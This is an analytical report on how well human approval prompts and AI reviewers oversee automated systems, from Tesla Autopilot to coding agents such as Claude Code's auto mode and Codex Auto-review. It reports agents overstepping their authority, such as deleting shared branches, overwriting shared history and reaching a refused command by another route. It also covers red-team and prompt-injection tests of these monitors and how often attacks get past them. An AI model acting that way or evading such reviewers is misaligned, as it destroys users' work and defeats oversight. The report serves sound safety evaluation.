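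Tesla no longer includes Autopilot in new cars in the United States. They come with cruise control, according to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*, and buyers who also want the car to steer have to subscribe to Full Self-Driving for $99 a month. Existing owners keep the features they bought, according to Carscoops. Full Self-Driving also tries to handle junctions, traffic lights and turns, but it still requires an attentive driver, so Tesla has given the car more to do while keeping the same safeguard.

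In 2026, NHTSA stepped up an investigation of about 3.2 million vehicles over how Full Self-Driving handles poor visibility and whether its warnings work, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly on, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Redactions in the federal records make it hard for the public to learn what part the systems played.

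### Torque, cameras and limits on where the system runs

A torque sensor is the weakest constraint of the three because it detects only what the driver does to the wheel. The NTSB calls this kind of monitoring inadequate in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

A camera can detect that a driver with one hand on the wheel is reading a phone, and some Teslas have a camera in the rear-view mirror that monitors attentiveness. But drivers can cover a camera, and it can't always detect where they are looking. Trained people studied Mueller and colleagues' video frame by frame and still could not classify the driver's gaze in about a third of the initial reminders, partly because of darkness and sunglasses. A carmaker's camera may work better at night, but no monitoring system on the market can detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

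Carmakers can also prevent a system from running where it isn't suitable. Tesla's manual says that Autosteer is intended for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic. But drivers can use it on other roads, where the software only restricts the car's speed, typically to 5 miles an hour above the speed limit. Tesla can enforce a stricter rule, as it does with Navigate on Autopilot. That feature, which changes lanes and follows a route, works only on controlled-access highways and hands over to ordinary Autosteer when the car leaves one.

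Such a rule could have made a difference in some fatal crashes. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (NTSB, 2017) attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed the car's driver to stop paying attention for long periods and to use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. The NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for. In July 2023, someone died when another Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry turning across a rural highway in Virginia.

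A restriction of this kind is an enforced limit, so it would have worked no matter how inattentive the drivers were. But it would not have prevented crashes on freeways, such as the one involving the bagel, and drivers would have lost Autosteer on many roads where it usually works. An inattentive driver might also have crashed without Autopilot.

### Tesla's case

Tesla's main defence is that it told drivers what the system could not do. In its lawsuit against California, it argued that nobody could buy or use its driver-assistance features without seeing clear, repeated statements that they do not make the car autonomous. The manual supports this, warning that Autosteer may not stop even for objects that completely block the lane. But telling drivers about a limitation doesn't ensure that they trust the system the right amount, because they also learn from experience, and most of the time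 they see Autopilot steer competently.

Tesla also relies on its safety record. In its quarterly *Vehicle Safety Report*, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot in use in the third quarter of 2024, compared with one per 1.29 million miles for Tesla drivers not using it. If the two groups of miles were comparable, Autopilot would be associated with more than 80 per cent fewer crashes per mile.

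NHTSA objected that Tesla doesn't receive data on every crash. Its cars mainly send data when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deployed in only 18 per cent of the crashes reported to police in 2021. A car also can't send data if it has no mobile signal or the impact damages its antenna. Comparing Tesla's figures with national statistics that include minor crashes is therefore misleading. The missing data has less effect on the comparison between Teslas with and without Autopilot, because Tesla counts crashes in both groups in much the same way.

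That comparison is also misleading because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose Autopilot has no effect on safety, and cars crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere (these numbers are invented). If 95 per cent of Autopilot miles but only 30 per cent of other miles are on highways, there will be one crash per 4.2 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.3 million without it, so Autopilot will appear to be about three times as safe. The published averages therefore can't establish whether Tesla's claim is true. They also measure the car and driver together, so they can't be used to work out how much the attention check contributes.

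### Who benefits from a nominal human check

If a driver is officially in charge but not paying attention, the arrangement may protect the manufacturer more than the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made this argument more generally in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame and protect the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. She argued that in both cases, attention to the operators' mistakes obscured the role of the system's design.

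Autopilot fits this description in some ways. Tesla's manual makes the driver responsible at all times, while the car does most of the driving and gives the driver little reason to stay alert. But a Tesla driver arguably has much more control than Elish's argument assumes, because pressing the brake switches Autosteer off, and in many crashes the driver had several seconds to do so. The driver also hasn't always taken all the blame. In 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay $240 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026).

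This reply is persuasive about the law, since courts and regulators can divide responsibility, but less persuasive about control. Five seconds is plenty of time for someone who is watching the road, but not for someone who first has to look up from a phone and work out what is happening. Drivers are partly to blame for looking away, but Tesla could foresee that some would.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people are mostly unable to do this job. In his view, the policies nonetheless create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt faulty algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the resulting harm. His reasoning also applies to a car that regulators and buyers accept because a human is supposed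 to be supervising it.

One could reply that imperfect supervision is better than none. The drivers who told IIHS that they had suddenly had to take over may well have prevented crashes, and Autopilot would be far more dangerous with no driver. Green could accept this, because he doesn't propose simply removing the human. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it effectively before relying on that oversight. By the same standard, Tesla would have had to find out before selling Autopilot whether drivers who satisfied the torque sensor were watching the road.

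## Approval prompts in coding agents: how often people catch a dangerous command

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, usually with the programmer's own access, so one bad command can delete months of work or send a password to a stranger. As a safeguard, they commonly ask for permission before each action that might do harm. The agent can wait for an answer, which gives the programmer more time to decide than a driver supervising Autopilot, who may have only seconds to react.

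### What the user sees

Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is the best-documented example. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, it reads and searches files without asking. In manual mode, it asks before it edits a file or runs most shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start a program or delete a folder, for example. Manual mode used to be the default. Since August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen a different default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second AI model allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

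Anthropic's documentation includes a sample prompt from manual mode. Under the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs shell commands), the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), and the question "Do you want to proceed?" with four choices.

| Choice | What happens |
|---|---|
| Yes | Claude Code runs the command this time. |
| Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test * | Claude Code runs it and saves a rule that allows all commands starting with `npm test` in this project, including in future sessions. |
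| Yes, and switch to auto mode | Claude Code runs it, and an automatic reviewer takes over most later decisions. |
| No | Claude Code stops. If the user adds a comment, Claude receives it as the reason and carries on working. |

When a user refuses a command, Claude Code's ordinary software blocks it, and the AI model can't overrule the refusal. But the refusal applies only to that command, and there is often another way to do the same thing. Anthropic warns that even a standing rule against a command won't match the same program when Claude starts it in a different form.

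The second choice, to stop the prompts for a command, allows more than it appears to. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's files define under that name, and the agent may later edit those files. A user who stops the prompts for `npm test` therefore approves it without knowing what it will run in the future, much as Android users approved a permission once without knowing how an app would use it.

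### What users approve and what they switch off

Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August they accepted 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's announcement of the new default. Users may have become less careful, and newer models may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many people click through by reflex, but accepts that most of the commands are probably safe, and a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of the safe ones too.

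The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply accept whatever it proposes. A plan may be easier to judge than a command. Wang and colleagues observe that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives users less information than a plan or a display of changes to a file. But people can reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans they catch.

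Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent of these rules allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is almost the same.

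A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. Anthropic also reports that 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62 per cent figure is hard to interpret because it combines users who exempted one harmless command with users who turned off every prompt.

### An experiment with one dangerous command per session

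Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands people stop. The testers took part in a coding study, in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured.

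Anthropic compared the testers' answers with its automatic review of the same commands. The testers refused 143 commands, or 13.6 per cent, while automatic review blocked 937, or 89 per cent.

| | Automatic review blocked it | Automatic review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic published the 800 and the 6, and the other two numbers follow by subtraction. On these figures, the testers would have added little protection beyond the automatic reviewer. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that automatic review missed, or about 5 per cent, though six cases are too few for a precise estimate.

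Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They refused about 17 per cent of those that appeared early, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The rate for automatic review stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start, which would explain part of the decline.

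The 13.6 per cent catch rate applies only to dangerous commands that trigger a prompt. The share of all dangerous actions that prompts stop is that rate multiplied by the share that trigger one. If dangerous actions are equally common in sessions with and without prompts, and prompts are off in a quarter of sessions, then at most 75 per cent of dangerous actions trigger a prompt. Prompts would therefore stop at most about 10 per cent of all dangerous actions. Broad allow-rules would reduce that further.

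### How far to trust the result

The experiment probably made people seem worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose and may not have known what was normal for the project. They may also have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was harmless. Survey results in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) support this concern. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 82 per cent said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment.

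Other features of the evaluation probably made people look better. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, while a real one may look routine. The command also replaced the text of an ordinary prompt, so it may have looked out of place. This could also have helped automatic review, which checks whether an action fits what the user asked for. Most real sessions contain no dangerous command, so the low-prevalence effect would make people miss more of them in daily work. Knowing about the evaluation could have helped testers by making them more careful in general, or hurt them by making them concentrate on the coding.

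Each tester saw only one planted command, which doesn't bias the average but hides differences between people. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the command, or a seventh of them may have read every prompt while the rest read none. The difference matters to employers because in the second case they could give the risky work to the careful people.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was announcing that automatic review would become the default, so it had a reason to want manual approval to do badly. It designed the comparison and hasn't published the list of commands. It also gives no false alarm rate for either the people or the automatic reviewer in this experiment. That rate matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. Everyday use gives a rough estimate of the rate for people. Claude Code's users refuse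 3 per cent of all prompts, so they can't be refusing much more than 3 per cent of the harmless ones. If the testers behaved similarly, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one. Some of them were evidently reading the prompts, but most weren't reading closely enough to catch the dangerous commands.

These limits would have to be severe to reverse the result. Even if the testers' real catch rate were four times as high, it would be 54 per cent, still far below 89. People can catch more than half of dangerous actions when danger is common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people outside the software industry blocked 59.6 per cent of an agent's overreach when they had to approve every action, but 7 of the 18 actions they judged were overreach. The 13.6 per cent is therefore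 an estimate for one situation, in which a clearly dangerous command turns up once in a long series of routine ones. That is closer than Yan's study to how people use coding agents.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. These users had real work at stake, which partly answers the objection about paid testers. But users chose which mode to work in, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest tasks.

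### Why practitioners say yes

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others to see how common the interviewees' experiences were. In the survey, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skim them, and 20.6 per cent approve by default. In answer to another question, 70.1 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions.

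These answers are hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. If nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read every prompt carefully, they should have caught far more of the clearly dangerous commands. Working practitioners may be more careful than paid testers, but they may also overestimate how careful they are, as many Android users did. A third of the survey respondents admitted they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

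The interviews suggest several reasons why people approve requests without much thought. One practitioner said that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. A third said they often give approvals little thought because they are rushing to deliver something. Some relied on a sandbox to limit any damage, which can be a sound reason to pay less attention if the sandbox works.

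Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" 40 times may want the agent to have that permission, or may only want to get back to work. A system that learns from those clicks could permanently allow actions that a tired user approved out of habit.

In the survey, 76.6 per cent of people said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they do so for requests they didn't expect. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it depends on dangerous requests looking different from ordinary ones.

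Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action. For any single type, between 21 and 36 per cent said they often approved it without close review, and 64 per cent said so for at least one type. That last figure was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 per cent among the rest, which is not a reliable difference. Reviewing the code afterwards may not reveal what an action did, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

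Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that telling developers about accidents won't be enough to make them read the prompts. It doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless, because people who approve freely may see more go wrong.

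Developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines of a file have changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues point out that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

### Prompts that nobody saw and prompts that nobody could judge

Prompts can fail even when the user is paying attention. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness without showing harm. The researchers classified 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its labels.

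They found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of those, the agent acted without a prompt because the user had switched prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. The two groups add up to 111, so six cases involved both problems.

A request to run `python3 setup.py` belongs to the second group. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, which the prompt doesn't show. Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In one example, the user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace a single word in a file. The replacement would have fitted on one line, but the prompt showed a chain of commands that also checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, and searched for the result.

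Clearer prompts could have helped in the 31 cases at most, since most of the other users never saw a prompt. But Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because people switch prompts off when there are too many and they give too little information. We can't tell from the reports how often prompts work, because someone who refuses a bad command has little reason to report it. User review contributed to fewer cases than the AI model (168) or the software around the model (218).

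Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was reversible, 31 per cent were easy to repair, 29 per cent took substantial effort, and 40 per cent involved at least some permanent loss. A prompt that shows only the command doesn't show the user how reversible the damage could be.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports the results of over 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players had to approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The results allow a rough comparison between different kinds of dangerous command. They don't measure how many threats people catch at work, because about 34 per cent of the game's commands were threats, players knew to look for them, and some may have blocked nearly everything to score well on threats.

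Players missed only 11.7 per cent of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4 per cent of commands that were also supposed to be clearly dangerous. The two groups may have differed in skill, but such a large gap suggests that many testers would have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it.

Other commands couldn't be judged from the prompt alone. Players approved `npm run analyze` 64.7 per cent of the time, more than any other threat. The command normally runs a harmless analysis, but in the game it also sent data to an outside server, as the agent's history just above the prompt showed. Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45 per cent of requests to delete a folder of generated files that the project could easily recreate. Asking people to be more suspicious would probably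 lead them to block even more harmless commands.

### Watching instead of approving

Some users who stop answering prompts may instead supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. The paper also counted interruptions per turn, which is a stretch of work between one instruction and the next. Experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

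Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, which would slow the work down without necessarily making it safer. It thinks being in a position to intervene matters more.

The interruption figures give only limited support to that view. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the increase may also come from switching off prompts, because users who can no longer redirect Claude by refusing a request have to interrupt it instead.

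Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and another 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

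Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with other precautions, but found none. These developers approved more actions without close review when a prompt did appear, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, since someone can watch an agent closely to keep the work on course and still approve its commands without checking them carefully. But watching is a poor substitute for refusing an irreversible action, because a user who interrupts a deletion a second after seeing it has usually lost the files already.

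### What prompts do achieve

Prompts stop some dangerous commands, and a person who reads every prompt may stop many more than the average user does. Anthropic concedes in its March article that replacing careful manual approval with automatic review is arguably a step backwards, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Prompts also help users keep track of what the agent is doing. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues found individual permission messages easy to understand, but lost track of what the agent was doing after bypassing the prompts. Even a skimmed prompt can show a user that the agent has moved from editing a web page to changing a database. The user can then refuse and explain what they wanted. A count of dangerous commands leaves out this benefit, and none of these studies measured how often it occurs.

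A prompt can also create a record of consent if the software saves the answers, which could help a company work out later who allowed an action and when. But the record would prove only that someone clicked, and it could lead people to blame a user who had no realistic way of judging the command, as Elish warned about human operators in general. Only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit their agents' actions, though 57.9 per cent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents wanted lasting records or audit logs.

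In *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri proposes making approval more meaningful by having users type a plain-language prediction of what the agent is about to do before they approve an action. The software then compares the prediction with what the agent does. A user who can't predict the action has a good reason to refuse it. But few people would type 50 predictions in an afternoon, so the method would probably suit only rare, irreversible actions.

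## Automatic review in place of the prompt: Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by asking users less often. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic released auto mode to Team customers as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and to everyone on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The company began making auto mode the default on some plans on 14 August, and by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripts that run Claude Code with nobody present still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for protected health data.

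### How auto mode decides

Claude Code puts each proposed action through a fixed series of steps, described in Anthropic's *permission modes*. Ordinary software first checks the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest "allow" rules, such as those that permit anything run through Python. Many users had such rules in manual mode, so more of their agent's commands get checked when they switch to auto mode.

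Next, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except for some protected files. Programmers can review those edits afterwards with version control, which stores earlier versions of the files. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file, and the actions that Claude has taken or now proposes. Anthropic leaves out Claude's explanations so that Claude can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It also leaves out the contents of files and web pages, because they could contain prompt injections. The reviewer therefore lacks some useful information. For example, if Claude proposes to cancel a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude looked up the name or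 made it up.

Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer different information. When the reviewer also received Claude's messages and the results of its actions, it did worse on real dangerous actions. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had clearly requested. Anthropic has since added a few facts about the agent's surroundings to the reviewer's input. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for such work and includes the result in that input.

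The review has a fast stage and a slow stage. In the fast stage, the model answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, and it is instructed to block if in doubt. If the model allows the action, it runs immediately. Otherwise, the slow stage begins, and the model reasons about the same material before making a final decision.

### One vague request

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its staff's agents misbehaved. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, which can be stored on the programmer's computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. Claude listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

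In auto mode, listing the branches should pass without review because it changes nothing. The deletion goes to the reviewer, whose fast stage should flag it because it destroys shared data. The slow stage then decides whether the user authorised it. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorised, so the deletion isn't authorised just because it is related to the request. Anthropic gives this as an example of an action that auto mode would block, because the request was vague, the deletion can't be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

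Claude receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer approach, not to work around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask which ones the user meant. The user gets a notification and can approve the command for another try from a list of recently blocked actions. They can also give permission in the conversation, but they have to be specific. "You can delete branches" probably wouldn't clear the block, but naming the branches on the server might. That permission would normally cover only that deletion.

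If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

Users can also tighten the limits by writing an instruction such as "don't push", and the reviewer then blocks matching actions. But the reviewer finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and it can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

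### False alarms and missed dangers

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday use, on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in their sessions, and on 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless everyday actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
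| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow stage reviews only actions that the fast stage flagged, so it can release actions but can't catch any that the fast stage missed. Among the 10,000 everyday actions, it reduced the number of blocks from about 850 to about 40. It also released some of the dangerous actions that the fast stage had flagged.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are and how much damage they do. If 10 out of 10,000 actions were dangerous (an invented figure), the fast stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones on average. The two stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and miss 1.7 dangerous ones. The slow stage lets through one more dangerous action for every 800 or so needless blocks it avoids. That may be worthwhile if the dangerous action destroys an afternoon's work,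 but not if it deletes a customer database.

Needless blocks are also less trouble for the user than needless prompts, because Claude usually finds another way to continue and the user may not have to do anything.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

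The 17 per cent figure means about nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The estimate of the false alarm rate is much more precise, at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, because it comes from 10,000 actions.

These ranges account only for chance. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer may be more likely to miss those.

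### The case for making it the default

By August, Anthropic had evidence from real sessions and from two outside organisations, as well as from its experiment with paid testers.

The evidence from real sessions comes from Anthropic itself, which compared flagged sessions and found serious unintended harm in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had an AI model grade each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant deleting rows from a live database and 10 meant leaking a company's entire source code. Serious harm meant a severity of 7 or above, but auto mode had the lower rate at every level Anthropic tested.

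Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions or the share of each mode's sessions that its systems flagged, so the comparison can't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. If, for illustration, the systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then look slightly worse. If the systems flagged both modes equally often, auto mode would look much better.

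Users also chose their own mode. Many manual users had exempted commands from prompts, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands nobody was asked to approve.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo tested the reviewer again with attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

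That combined figure may make the reviewer look slightly better than it is, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12 per cent, it fell to about 8 per cent. Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates but lists difficulties that developers of such reviewers face, such as obtaining a user's informed consent without disrupting a task that runs for days.

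Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, involving harms such as fraud and the theft of sensitive data, and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a similar automatic reviewer, was 5.83 per cent.

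This is mostly evidence about the models, since auto mode had very few successful attacks left to stop. With permission checks off and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time, so OpenAI's reviewer and sandbox together prevented about 70 per cent of them.

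A result of zero also does not rule out risk. Repeats of one scenario are likely to turn out alike, so the test may be closer to 72 independent trials than to 720. If attacks worked in 4 per cent of such scenarios, a test of 72 would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, in late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in three or four out of five runs.

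### Tests that Anthropic did not commission

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test of vague requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. This result is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent, because the researchers chose difficult cases and tested the early version. But such cases may be fairly common if users' requests are rarely precise, as Wang and colleagues believe.

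In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 682 tasks in which an agent would cause harm by simply doing as it was asked. Harm occurred in 14.8 per cent of tasks with auto mode and 19.7 per cent with no approval system. However, the agent also completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode, 44.0 per cent compared with 57.4 per cent without it. Neither the agent nor the reviewer used an Anthropic model, and the unprotected agent ran outside Claude Code. The result is therefore a better test of auto mode's design than of how it performs for Anthropic's customers.

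Wu, Chen and colleagues think that a lack of information is a bigger problem for reviewers of this kind than a lack of strictness. For example, `make clean` may delete only temporary files in one project but source code in another, depending on a file in the project. They built a reviewer that runs each command in an isolated workspace, examines the effects and undoes them if they are unacceptable. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with theirs, using the same models, harm fell from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent.

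### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, and a separate AI agent reviews requests to go beyond it, for example to use the internet or change files elsewhere. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode, but went instead to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the seven denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

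OpenAI's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically sees the results of earlier actions and the messages the agent showed the user, but not the agent's private reasoning. This gives it more context, but it also means the reviewer reads material that Anthropic withheld as a precaution.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of dangerous overreach. Anthropic's reviewer caught 83 per cent, but the figures aren't comparable because Anthropic used real cases. OpenAI's reviewer also approved 99.1 per cent of the requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. If those users were right, false alarms made up 0.9 per cent of the requests it reviewed, and less than 0.1 per cent of all actions because so few needed review.

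Codex users can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the action again and can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This is unusual for a feature that replaces asking the user.

### Whether a model can know what the user wants

Anthropic claims that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, but not that it is as safe as a careful person. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

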